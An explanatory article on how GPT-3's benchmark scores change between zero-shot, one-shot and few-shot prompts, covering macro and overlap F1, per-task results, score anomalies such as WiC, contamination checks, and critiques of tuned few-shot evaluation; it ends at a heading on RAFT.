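# How GPT-3's performance depends on the number of examples in its prompt, compared with zero-shot prompting

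## GPT-3, prompts with examples, and how classification is scored

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI described in May 2020 and withdrew in January 2024. It became known for doing many tasks better when its prompt contained a few solved examples than when it contained only an instruction. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model and measured this effect on more than two dozen datasets. The apparent size of the effect depends a good deal on the score used, and the paper uses the label "F1" for scores that measure quite different things.

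### The model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to everything that might come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*: after "so long and thanks for", the word "all" should get a high probability and "of" a low one. The program works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A GPT-3 token averaged about 0.7 of a word. To write text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer text.

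A neural network computes the probabilities using numbers called parameters (loosely, weights). Training runs the network over a vast amount of text and adjusts the parameters, a little at a time, to make the token that actually came next more probable.

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was the largest of eight models of the same general design. The smallest had 125 million. OpenAI trained each on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. All eight had a context window, the most text a model can take in at once, of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 English words. Any examples had to fit in this window along with the question. According to Jurafsky and Martin, current models can take in tens or hundreds of thousands of words, or more.

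GPT-3 was also a base model, trained only to predict the next token. The assistants most people have used since then are instruction-tuned, which means their developers trained a base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. On its page for *davinci-002*, a later base model, OpenAI warns that such models "are not trained with instruction following". The original GPT-3 could only continue the text it received, even when that text was an instruction.

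Developers can no longer use the model through OpenAI's standard interface. OpenAI opened a text-completion service to developers in June 2020. By July 2023, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, a newer chat interface accounted for 97% of developers' use of its GPT models, and OpenAI announced that the older models would be retired. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists January 4, 2024 as the shutdown date for "davinci", the developer name for the largest base GPT-3. The suggested replacement, davinci-002, had its own shutdown date of September 28, 2026. Outside researchers therefore cannot easily rerun the 2020 tests on the original model.

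### One task, three prompts

A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model to continue. Suppose the task is to decide whether a film review is favourable. This prompt contains an instruction and the review in question, and nothing else:

```
Decide whether the film review is Positive or Negative.

Review: Two hours of my life that I will never get back.
Sentiment:
```

The prompt ends where the answer should go. To classify the text, one compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Positive" and "Negative" as the next token and picks the label with the higher probability. Jurafsky and Martin explain sentiment classification in the same way.

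The next prompt adds one solved case:

```
Decide whether the film review is Positive or Negative.

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: Two hours of my life that I will never get back.
Sentiment:
```

And this one has four:

```
Decide whether the film review is Positive or Negative.

Review: A warm, funny film with a superb cast.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: The plot makes no sense and the jokes fall flat.
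Sentiment: Negative

Review: I have already booked tickets to see it again.
Sentiment: Positive

Review: The best thing about it was the popcorn.
Sentiment: Negative

Review: Two hours of my life that I will never get back.
Sentiment:
```

A demonstration, or example, is an input together with its correct answer, and K is the number of demonstrations in a prompt. A prompt is zero-shot when K = 0, one-shot when K = 1, and few-shot when it has several or more demonstrations. Brown and colleagues typically set K between 10 and 100 because that was how many fit in GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. If a short review with its label takes 20 tokens, about a hundred fit. If the task is to answer questions about a 400-token passage, only four demonstrations fit alongside the passage being asked about.

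GPT-3's 175 billion parameters do not change when it processes any of these three prompts. The demonstrations are part of the input, and they affect the answer only through the intermediate values that the network computes to produce the next-token probabilities. The network does not keep those values after it answers, so a second user who then sent the zero-shot prompt would get no benefit from the four reviews above.

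In-context learning is when a model does a task better because of text in its prompt, without training on that task. Brown and colleagues meant the term to be neutral about whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training. Some earlier work had used "zero-shot" for any method that did not change the model's weights, even if the prompt contained demonstrations. The GPT-3 paper instead names each setting by the number of demonstrations in the prompt.

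Fine-tuning is the older way to get a model to do a task. It uses labelled examples, usually thousands to hundreds of thousands of them, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error between its outputs and the correct labels. The resulting model is specialised for that task and no longer needs demonstrations in its prompt. Fine-tuning usually gives strong scores, but every task needs a new dataset, and the model may learn quirks of that dataset and so do badly on slightly different inputs.

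SuperGLUE is a benchmark of eight language-understanding tasks (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019). BERT-Large, one of the fine-tuned models that Brown and colleagues compared with GPT-3, had trained on about 125,000 labelled SuperGLUE examples. GPT-3's prompts held 32 examples per task, or 256 across all eight. Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3, though they noted that it was possible.

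### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

In a classification task, the answer must come from a fixed set of labels, called the label space. The obvious score is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Accuracy works well when the labels are about equally common, but a model that never predicts a rare label loses little accuracy.

The alternative is to score each label separately. Take the label Neutral. Precision is the share of the model's Neutral answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the truly Neutral items that the model labelled Neutral. A model that answers Neutral once, correctly, and misses nine other cases has perfect precision and a recall of 0.1. Class F1 combines the two through their harmonic mean:

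F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. For the model just described it is 0.18, while an ordinary average would be a misleadingly high 0.55. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, also writes the harmonic mean in terms of counts, as twice the number of correct answers for the class, divided by the number of times the model gave that label plus the number of times the label was true. If a model never uses a label, precision is zero divided by zero, but the count form still gives 0.

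Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the class F1 scores, so each class counts equally, however few items it has. This invented example has 100 film reviews, of which only 6 are neutral. Rows show the true labels and columns show the model's answers.

| True label | Answered Positive | Answered Negative | Answered Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 48 | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| Negative | 2 | 42 | 0 | 44 |
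| Neutral | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 0 | 100 |

The model is right on 48 + 42 = 90 reviews, so its accuracy is 90%. Class by class, it looks like this:

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 48/53 = 0.91 | 48/50 = 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Negative | 42/47 = 0.89 | 42/44 = 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Neutral | no Neutral answers | 0/6 = 0 | 0 |

Macro F1 is (0.93 + 0.92 + 0) / 3, or 0.62. The model does well on two classes and fails on the third, which accuracy barely reflects.

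Now suppose the model gets three of the six neutral reviews right, one that it had called Positive and two that it had called Negative, and its other answers stay the same. Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, while macro F1 rises from 0.62 to 0.85. On a small test set, a large jump in macro F1 can come from just a few changed answers, in this case three out of a hundred.

A handout for a Stanford course on natural language understanding gives a harsher example with 1,270 items, most of them neutral. About 81% of the predictions are right, but the class F1 scores are 0.19, 0.19 and 0.90, and macro F1 is 0.43.

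Guessing gives a baseline for macro F1. Opitz shows that on a large dataset with n classes, random guessing gets a macro F1 of at most 1/n, or about 0.33 with three classes. Always giving the most common answer does worse. In the film-review table, always answering Positive would give an accuracy of 50% and a macro F1 of 0.22.

Two formulas go by the name macro F1. The first takes the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. The second averages precision over the classes, averages recall over the classes, and then takes the harmonic mean of those two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that the two can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank the same classifiers in a different order. Both give 0.62 on the film reviews, but on the Stanford table the second gives 0.48 instead of 0.43. Wang and colleagues specify the first formula for SuperGLUE, and macro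 F1 has that meaning from here on.

### The other score called F1

Reading-comprehension tests use the name F1 for a different measure, overlap F1. The model writes out its answer in words, so there are no classes to average over, and the score measures how closely its wording matches a reference answer supplied by a person. The usual method goes back to Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, a dataset of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. It is still in use, and *BOS Summary* (2026) describes each step. The scorer puts both answers in lower case, removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and counts the tokens that the two answers share. Precision is the shared count divided by the length of the model's answer, recall is the shared count divided by the length of the reference, and F1 is their harmonic mean, as before.

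Overlap F1 depends partly on phrasing. One SQuAD question asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals, and the reference answer is "within a cloud", which counts as two tokens because articles are dropped before scoring. If a model answers "within a storm cloud", it has three tokens, two of them shared, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and overlap F1 is 0.8. If it answers "in a cloud", only "cloud" matches and the score is 0.5, although most people would mark the answer as correct.

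When a question has several reference answers, the model's answer is scored against the one it matches best, and the dataset's score is the average over all questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues also call this average "macro-averaged", but it is taken over questions and has nothing to do with rare classes.

Brown and colleagues use "F1" for both kinds of score, in one case within a single table, and print them on a scale of 0 to 100. Which one is meant depends on the dataset:

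| Dataset | What the model has to do | What "F1" means |
|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank (CB) | Choose one of three labels for a pair of texts | Macro F1 |
| MultiRC | Judge each candidate answer to a question true or false | F1 over all the answer options, written F1a |
| ReCoRD | Fill a gap in a sentence with a name from a news article | Overlap F1, best match among the accepted names |
| CoQA, QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 | Answer questions about a passage | Overlap F1 |

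CommitmentBank is the only one of SuperGLUE's eight tasks with an F1 averaged over classes. Five of the others use accuracy alone. In CommitmentBank, the model must judge whether the writer of a short text is committed to the truth of a clause inside it. Wang and colleagues added F1 because neutral cases were relatively scarce, as in the film reviews above. They average accuracy and F1 to get the task's score.

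It is also a very small dataset, with 250 examples for training, 57 for development (labelled data held out for choosing settings) and 250 for testing. On the 57 development examples, one more correct answer raises accuracy by nearly two points, and a single answer in the rare class can change macro F1 by considerably more.

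## What the GPT-3 paper measured with no examples, one example and many

Brown and colleagues tested each of their eight models on every task with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) and many examples (few-shot). From here on, "GPT-3" without a size means the largest model. On most tasks it did better with one example than with none, and better still with many. But the gain ranged from nothing to more than 50 points (on a word-scrambling task). At least one of the published zero-shot scores is almost certainly wrong.

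### How the tests worked

For a task with K = 50, the prompt for each test question contained a new random selection of 50 solved questions from the task's training set, separated by one or two line breaks and followed by the test question without its answer. Some prompts also began with an instruction or a heading.

Some datasets have no labelled training set to draw demonstrations from. For LAMBADA and StoryCloze, which both ask for the end of a passage, Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from the development set and scored the model on the test set. Winograd, a set of 273 sentences that each contain an ambiguous pronoun, is not split at all, so the demonstrations and the test questions came from the same 273 sentences. On two SuperGLUE tasks, MultiRC and WSC, the same demonstrations preceded every test question, so an unlucky draw would affect every answer instead of averaging out.

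On tasks with a fixed set of options, the program compared how probable GPT-3 made each one, as with the film reviews. The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so the program compared likelihood per token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "ice cream" is two tokens with a probability of 0.2 each and "soup" is one token with a probability of 0.1. "Ice cream" as a whole has a probability of 0.04, which is lower than that of "soup", but its likelihood per token is 0.2, which is higher.

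Three multiple-choice datasets (ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE) used a different correction, because it gave better scores on the development set:

score = P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:")

The denominator is the option's probability after "Answer:" alone. Dividing by it removes the advantage of options that are common words. If "water" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 after "Answer:" alone, its score is 2. If "lichen" has probabilities of 0.006 and 0.001, its score is 6, so it is chosen even though "water" was more probable after the question.

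On Winograd and its larger successor Winogrande, the program put each candidate noun in place of the pronoun and compared the probabilities of the rest of the sentence. For tasks with two labels, Brown and colleagues replaced labels such as 1 and 0 with words such as "True" and "False" and treated the task as multiple choice.

GPT-3 generated free-text answers, such as translations, by beam search, which extends several partial answers at each step and keeps the most probable ones (four in these tests). A length penalty compensates for longer answers being less probable.

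Brown and colleagues reported test-set scores when the test labels were public. Other test sets are scored on outside servers, where GPT-3 was often too large to run, so for most of those tasks they reported development-set scores. The exceptions were SuperGLUE, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and PIQA (questions about how everyday physical things work), for which they got few-shot results from the servers.

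### How many demonstrations each task had

K could be any number that fitted in the context window. More demonstrations generally helped, but not always. So where a task had separate development and test sets, Brown and colleagues tried a few values of K on the development set and used the best one on the test set. Their full results table lists these values:

| K | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 5 | QuAC and CoQA (conversations about a passage) |
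| 7 | Winograd |
| 10 | RACE (school English exams) |
| 15 | LAMBADA |
| 16 | SQuAD 2.0 |
| 20 | HellaSwag (choosing an ending), DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic on a passage), SAT analogies |
| 32 | All eight SuperGLUE tasks |
| 50 | Arithmetic, ARC (school science exams), PIQA, Winogrande, ANLI (does one text imply another?) |
| 64 | Factual questions answered from memory, translation |
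| 70 | StoryCloze |
| 100 | Word scrambling, OpenBookQA (science questions) |

Passage length explains the low values at the top, except for Winograd, whose items are single sentences. A QuAC passage can run to several hundred words, so five passages with their questions nearly fill the context window.

The listed K may not apply to every model size. The smallest model has identical one-shot and few-shot scores on more than a dozen tasks, including Winograd (63.4), PIQA (64.3) and the SAT analogies (30.5). This would be expected if K = 1 had scored best for that model on the development set.

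### Scores by type of task

The table below lists GPT-3's scores on nineteen of the tests, ordered by the gain from zero-shot to few-shot. BLEU, the translation score, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Score | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Gain, zero to few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | Accuracy | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 46.2 |
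| WebQuestions | Accuracy | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 27.1 |
| Two-digit addition | Accuracy | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 23.1 |
| French to English | BLEU | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 18.0 |
| Natural Questions | Accuracy | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 15.3 |
| DROP | Overlap F1 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 12.9 |
| SAT analogies | Accuracy | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 11.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Overlap F1 | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 10.3 |
| OpenBookQA | Accuracy | 57.6 | 58.8 | 65.4 | 7.8 |
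| Winogrande | Accuracy | 70.2 | 73.2 | 77.7 | 7.5 |
| TriviaQA | Accuracy | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 6.9 |
| ANLI, round 3 | Accuracy | 34.5 | 35.1 | 40.2 | 5.7 |
| CoQA | Overlap F1 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 3.5 |
| QuAC | Overlap F1 | 41.5 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 2.8 |
| ARC Easy | Accuracy | 68.8 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 1.3 |
| HellaSwag | Accuracy | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| Winograd | Accuracy | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 0.3 |
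| ARC Challenge | Accuracy | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 | 0.1 |
| RACE, middle school | Accuracy | 58.4 | 57.4 | 58.1 | −0.3 |

WebQuestions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA contain factual questions, which GPT-3 had to answer without a passage to consult. On WebQuestions, its accuracy nearly tripled from zero-shot, to 41.5% with 64 demonstrations. T5-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had fine-tuned for this kind of question, got 37.4%. On TriviaQA, GPT-3's accuracy started much higher and rose only 7 points. To explain the difference, Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions in the other two datasets, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text.

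Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random arithmetic problems of each kind and counted only exact answers as correct. One example in the prompt raised accuracy on two-digit addition to 99.6%, from 76.9% with no examples. Accuracy on harder sums also improved, but from a lower starting point. On five-digit addition, it rose from under 1% with no examples to 9.3% with 50.

In translation, one demonstration added more than 7 BLEU points on average over six language pairs, and another 63 added about 4 more. Not all of the gain over zero-shot comes from the demonstrations, because the prompt format also changed. The zero-shot prompt was a question asking for the translation of a sentence, while the one-shot and few-shot prompts contained only sentences followed by an equals sign and their translations. LAMBADA's format also changed between settings, so on these tasks a comparison with zero-shot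 measures the combined effect of demonstrations and format.

The prompt may also explain CoQA's small gain. Each CoQA question is part of a conversation about a passage, and the prompt included the earlier questions with their correct answers. So even with K = 0, the prompt usually contained several answered questions about the same passage. Prompts for SQuAD 2.0 and RACE could also contain earlier questions with answers. On these three datasets, "zero-shot" means that the prompt had no examples from other passages, so the measured gain from adding examples is probably smaller than the gain over a prompt with no answered questions at all, though GPT-3 still gained 10 points on SQuAD 2.0.

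Examples in the prompt made no clear difference on Winograd or ARC Challenge. GPT-3 got 241 of the 273 Winograd sentences right with no examples (88.3%), 245 with one (89.7%) and 242 with many (88.6%). Its three scores on the 1,144 ARC Challenge questions were near 50% and less than two points apart, and chance alone can easily move such a score by a point or two.

GPT-3 also gained little from demonstrations on ANLI. The task has three possible answers, so guessing gets about 33%, and GPT-3 scored barely above that without demonstrations. With 50, it reached 40.2% on the third of the dataset's three rounds but stayed close to chance on the second. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 was weak on several tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text.

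The random choice of demonstrations adds noise to the scores. Brown and colleagues reran the few-shot tests with a different random draw as part of a separate check on the training data. WSC went from 75.0 to 76.9, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) from 77.5 to 76.0, CoQA from 85.0 to 86.0, and WiC, a SuperGLUE task, from 55.3 to 51.4. Gains of a point or two in the table above are therefore weak evidence of improvement, but a gain of 10 points is much larger than any of these changes.

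### Larger models gained more

Brown and colleagues averaged 42 accuracy scores for each model size. Zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so the gap between them widened. Brown and colleagues took the widening gap as a sign that larger models are better at in-context learning, but warned that the average was not a rigorous benchmark.

These are the same averages for three of the eight models, calculated from the paper's full results table. The last column covers only 26 benchmarks. It excludes the ten arithmetic tasks, the five word-scrambling tasks and WiC, whose zero-shot score is faulty.

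| Parameters | Zero-shot average | Few-shot average | Gap | Gap on the other 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 23.2 | 25.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 13 billion | 34.3 | 43.6 | 9.3 | 5.9 |
| 175 billion | 42.7 | 57.4 | 14.7 | 7.3 |

On the 26 benchmarks, the gain from demonstrations still grows with model size, but much less between the two largest models. The smallest model gained almost nothing, the 13-billion-parameter model gained about 6 points, and the 175-billion-parameter model gained just 1.5 points more than that. Across the full set of tasks, most of the growth in the gain between these two models comes from arithmetic and word scrambling, tasks that Brown and colleagues wrote themselves and that the smaller models could hardly do in any setting. For example, 50 demonstrations raised accuracy on three-digit addition from 1.4% to 8.4% with 13 billion parameters, and from 34.2% to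 80.4% with 175 billion.

Not all tasks follow the average. On TriviaQA, demonstrations raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by 15.7 points and GPT-3's by 6.9, because GPT-3 answered many of the questions correctly without them. The gain on two-digit addition also shrank, from 40 points to 23, because GPT-3 reached the maximum score of 100% with demonstrations. On SAT analogies, the gain grew from less than a point for the 13-billion-parameter model to 11.5 points for GPT-3.

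The gains behind the average were also uneven at the largest model size. Half of the 26 benchmarks gained less than 5 points from demonstrations, and three benchmarks (WebQuestions, BoolQ and CommitmentBank) accounted for about 40% of the total gain.

### The SuperGLUE average

SuperGLUE is the most common one-number summary of GPT-3's results. On the development sets, GPT-3's average score over the eight tasks was 58.2 zero-shot, 68.9 one-shot and 73.2 few-shot, with 32 examples. At face value, the first example added 10.7 points and the other 31 together added 4.3.

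Much of that first jump comes from WiC. Each WiC question shows two sentences that share a word and asks whether the word has the same meaning in both, so guessing gets about 50%. Yet in the full results table of Brown and colleagues, the zero-shot score is 0.00 for all eight model sizes.

Scores of zero from all eight models cannot be a real measure of ability. The WiC development set has 638 questions, and a model that answered yes every time would get about half of them right. To score zero, a model would have to work out every answer and then give the opposite one. A fault in the prompt or the scoring is far more likely. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, also called the WiC numbers "questionable" because the task has only two possible answers. They were building an open set of models at Meta to match GPT-3's sizes and had re-implemented its tests to compare the two.

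Each task counts for one-eighth of the average. WiC's one-shot score was 48.6, so its rise from zero added 48.6 / 8, or 6.1 points, to an average that rose by 10.7. The other seven tasks supplied the remaining 4.6. Here is the average with WiC left out:

| | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published average, eight tasks | 58.2 | 68.9 | 73.2 |
| WiC | 0.0 | 48.6 | 55.3 |
| MultiRC, mean of its two scores | 50.3 | 50.3 | 53.7 |
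| Average without WiC | 66.6 | 71.8 | 75.8 |
| Average without WiC and MultiRC | 69.3 | 75.4 | 79.4 |

Without WiC, the first demonstration adds 5.3 points instead of 10.7, and all 32 add 9.2 instead of 15.0. Keeping WiC but setting its zero-shot score to 50, the level of guessing, gives similar gains, with 4.4 points from the first demonstration. GPT-3 does not seem to have learned anything about WiC from demonstrations. Its few-shot score was 55.3 on the development set, 51.4 with a different draw of demonstrations and 49.4 on the test set, all close to guessing.

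A smaller problem is that MultiRC's one-shot scores are identical to its zero-shot scores on both of its measures at all eight model sizes. Sixteen exact matches can hardly be chance, so somebody probably copied one set of scores over the other, and it is not clear which set is right. Leaving out both MultiRC and WiC gives a first jump of 6.1 points and a total gain of 10.2, so the conclusion does not change much.

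Zhang and colleagues had trouble with MultiRC too. They could not reproduce GPT-3's published scores on it, even when they ran OpenAI's largest model through its API, and concluded that the two teams had probably tested the model in different ways. They left both WiC and MultiRC out of their averages. On the remaining 14 tasks, their models' averages were close to GPT-3's in the zero-shot setting but somewhat lower in the one-shot and few-shot settings. These results only partly support the published figures, because they come from a different model with different training data.

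Zhang and colleagues also found that scores on some tasks, including CommitmentBank and WSC, rose and fell erratically with model size, both for GPT-3 and for their own models. They blamed the tasks' small development sets. The WSC set has 104 questions, so each answer is worth about a point. The set for COPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, has 100. GPT-3 scored 91 on COPA zero-shot, 87 one-shot and 92 few-shot, so its highest and lowest scores differ by only five questions.

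GPT-3 scored 71.8 on the SuperGLUE test set in the few-shot setting, compared with 69.0 for a fine-tuned BERT-Large and 89.0 for the best fine-tuned model of the time. There are no zero-shot or one-shot scores on the test set, so every estimate of the gain from demonstrations comes from the development sets.

### Labelled examples outside the prompt

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) objected in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that GPT-3's results with 32 demonstrations in the prompt relied on many more than 32 labelled examples. Brown and colleagues tried different wordings and values of K and kept what scored best on the development sets, which often contain hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. Someone with only 32 could not have made those choices, or would have made them much less reliably.

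"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" calls the usual practice "tuned few-shot learning" and reserves "true few-shot learning" for cases where the few given examples are the only labelled data. To measure the difference, the paper tested nine models, from one with 82 million parameters up to GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. Each kind of fact had about 12 wordings of the prompt, and every prompt contained five examples.

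Perez and colleagues tried two ways to pick a wording with five examples. The first was cross-validation, a standard method in statistics. For each wording, they hid one example, put the other four in the prompt, and measured how much probability the model gave to the right answer for the hidden one. They repeated this for all five examples and chose the wording with the best overall result. The second method scored each example with only the earlier examples in the prompt.

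The wordings chosen by either method scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the wording that did best on held-out data. They beat a randomly chosen wording, but closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average wording and the best one. For GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best wording 21% of the time, against 9% for a random choice. Sometimes the chosen wording was much worse than average. Perez and colleagues tried up to 40 examples with the smaller models, which were cheaper to run, and found no consistent improvement.

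The pattern was similar on three of the SuperGLUE tasks (CommitmentBank, WiC and RTE, which asks whether one text implies another), although there were only three or four prompt wordings to choose from. The wording chosen without held-out data was almost always less accurate on average than the best one.

Subtracting 5 to 7 points from every GPT-3 few-shot score would be a mistake, because that figure measures the effect of wording with five demonstrations, mostly on one kind of task, and GPT-3's few-shot prompts usually had many more demonstrations. Wording also matters in the zero-shot setting. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings for WiC, for example, and Perez and colleagues point out that trying out zero-shot prompts and keeping the good ones also uses human supervision. Such tuning raises both zero-shot and few-shot scores.

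K, the number of examples in the prompt, is fixed in the zero-shot and one-shot settings, while the few-shot score is the best of several attempts with different values of K on the development set. This favours few-shot prompting a little, though nobody has published the size of the effect for GPT-3. It can hardly explain gains of 15 or 27 points on factual questions, but it could explain some of the gains of one or two points.

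The objection is more serious for comparisons with fine-tuned models. Comparing GPT-3's 32 examples per SuperGLUE task with BERT-Large's much larger training set leaves out any labelled data used to choose GPT-3's prompts. Perez and colleagues recommend that researchers count every example they used for any decision, list all the prompts they considered, and evaluate directly on the test set once they have chosen a method.

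### Test questions in the training data

GPT-3's training text came mostly from the web, and so did many of the test datasets. If a test question and its answer had appeared in training, GPT-3 could have repeated the answer from memory. Brown and colleagues tried to prevent this before training by deleting any passage that shared a run of 13 words with a test or development set. Because of a bug, the filter missed some overlaps, mainly in long documents such as books, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

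Instead, the GPT-3 paper measured the effect of overlap between the test and training data afterwards. It marked a test item as "dirty" if it shared a run of words with any training document (between 8 and 13 words for most tasks, depending on the usual length of an item) and as "clean" if it did not. It then compared the few-shot score on the clean items with the score on the whole set. If GPT-3 had been relying on memorised answers, the score on the clean items should have been lower.

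A quarter of the benchmarks had more than half of their items marked dirty, but in most cases removing those items hardly changed the score. GPT-3 scored 79.3 on all HellaSwag items and 79.2 on the clean ones. On WebQuestions, which had one of the largest gains from demonstrations, both scores were 41.5. Brown and colleagues concluded that either their test for overlap marked too many items or the overlap had little effect.

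The paper marks its PIQA and Winograd results with an asterisk because some test items may have been in the training data. On PIQA, the overlap check flagged 29% of the items, and the score fell from 82.3 on all items to 79.3 on the unflagged ones. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar fall, so the unflagged items may be harder. On Winograd, the check flagged 45% of the items, and the score fell from 88.6 to 86.2. A manual check confirmed that 132 of the 273 sentences were in the training data, though in a different format.

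The reading comprehension datasets looked the most contaminated at first, with more than 90% of the items in QuAC, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP marked dirty. But in every overlap that Brown and colleagues inspected, the training data contained the passage without the questions or answers. GPT-3 scored 36.5 on all of DROP and 29.5 on its clean items, but these were only 7% of the dataset and may have been of a different kind from the rest. QuAC had 38 clean items out of 7,353, too few to compare.

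To check whether GPT-3 had memorised its arithmetic answers, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" searched the training data for the three-digit test problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which would be unlikely if it were relying on a memorised table.

This check covers only few-shot scores, so it doesn't show how contamination affects the gain from demonstrations. A model that has memorised an answer can often produce it without examples, so contamination should also raise the zero-shot score and make the gain look smaller. This may partly explain why GPT-3 scored 88.3% on Winograd with no demonstrations and no more than 90% with any number of them.

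## How much classification F1 rises when labelled examples are added

When Brown and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 on CommitmentBank, its macro F1 rose from 42.8 with no examples in the prompt to 57.2 with 32. In *RAFT*, Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021) found a gain more than twice as large, from 29.2 to 62.7, on eleven practical classification tasks. The CommitmentBank result comes from 56 test questions, and the RAFT result from more than 28,000.

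### CommitmentBank

CommitmentBank's three labels are entailment (the writer is committed to the clause being true), contradiction (the writer is committed to it being false) and neutral (the writer is committed to neither). In one item, a speaker asks whether the other person thinks they are setting a trend, and the correct label for the clause "they are setting a trend" is neutral.

According to *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2019), at least eight people rated each clause from −3 (the writer is certain it is false) to +3 (certain it is true). An item got a label only if at least 80% of its ratings fell in one band: 1 to 3 for entailment, −3 to −1 for contradiction and 0 for neutral. The narrow neutral band is probably one reason why only 37 of the 556 items are neutral.

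These are GPT-3's scores, with a fixed answer for comparison:

| Prompt or method | Questions | Correct | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 56 (development) | 26 | 46.4 | 42.8 |
| One example | 56 (development) | 36 | 64.3 | 52.5 |
| 32 examples | 56 (development) | 46 | 82.1 | 57.2 |
| 32 examples | 250 (test) | 189 | 75.6 | 52.0 |
| Always "contradiction" | 56 (development) | 28 | 50.0 | 22.2 |

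Wang and colleagues list 57 development items, but the class counts that Jiang and de Marneffe give add up to 56 (23 entailment, 5 neutral and 28 contradiction). GPT-3's accuracies are possible with 56 items but not with 57.

With so few questions, chance can affect the scores a lot. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 6.7, 6.4 and 5.1 points for GPT-3's three development scores. The 36-point rise from zero to 32 examples is about four times the standard error of the difference, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The 18-point rise from adding the first example is only about twice its standard error.

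Macro F1 rose by just 14 points while accuracy rose by 36. The neutral class explains the gap. Brown and colleagues did not publish scores for each class, but the class counts and the two published scores together allow an inference. If GPT-3 with 32 examples got no neutral item right, that class had an F1 of 0, and the other two needed an average of about 86 to produce a macro F1 of 57.2. This set of answers, for instance, gives exactly the published accuracy and macro F1:

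| True label | Answered entailment | Answered neutral | Answered contradiction | Class F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (23) | 21 | 0 | 2 | 82 |
| Neutral (5) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Contradiction (28) | 3 | 0 | 25 | 89 |

Other patterns fit too, but none of them includes a correct neutral answer. If even one of the 46 correct answers had been neutral, macro F1 would have been above 64. GPT-3 also appears to have got none of the 16 neutral items right on the test set, since it scored 52.0 and a single correct answer among them would have put macro F1 above 54.

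With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 must have got at least one neutral item right, and with one example it almost certainly did too. It gave so many wrong answers that it could hardly have reached the published averages on entailment and contradiction alone. The extra examples therefore seem to have made GPT-3 much better at telling entailment from contradiction, while it lost whatever success it had on neutral items. The loss may come from the mix of examples, since only 16 of the 250 training items are neutral. A random draw of 32 contains two neutral items on average, and about one draw in ten contains none.

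A classifier that misses every neutral item cannot have a macro F1 above 66.7. If GPT-3 had answered "neutral" on one of the four neutral items that the table shows it labelled as entailment, its accuracy would have risen by less than two points, but its macro F1 would have risen by almost 12, from 57.2 to 68.9. That F1 increase is most of the gain that Brown and colleagues measured from 32 examples.

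With no examples, all seven smaller models scored below the 33% expected from random guessing among this task's three labels. The smallest got none of the 56 items right, although giving the same answer every time would have got at least five right. As with the WiC scores of zero, the zero-shot prompt or scoring may have been at fault. With one example, the smallest model had a macro F1 of 60.1, which is higher than GPT-3's score with 32. With 32 examples, the smallest model's score fell to 26.1. An F1 difference of ten points on this development set is weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

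Adding examples made little difference to F1 on MultiRC, the other SuperGLUE task whose F1 is computed from labels. GPT-3 scored 72.9 with no examples (though this may be the one-shot score) and 74.8 with 32. Wang and colleagues report that always giving the same answer scored 61.1 on the test set.

### RAFT: eleven practical tasks

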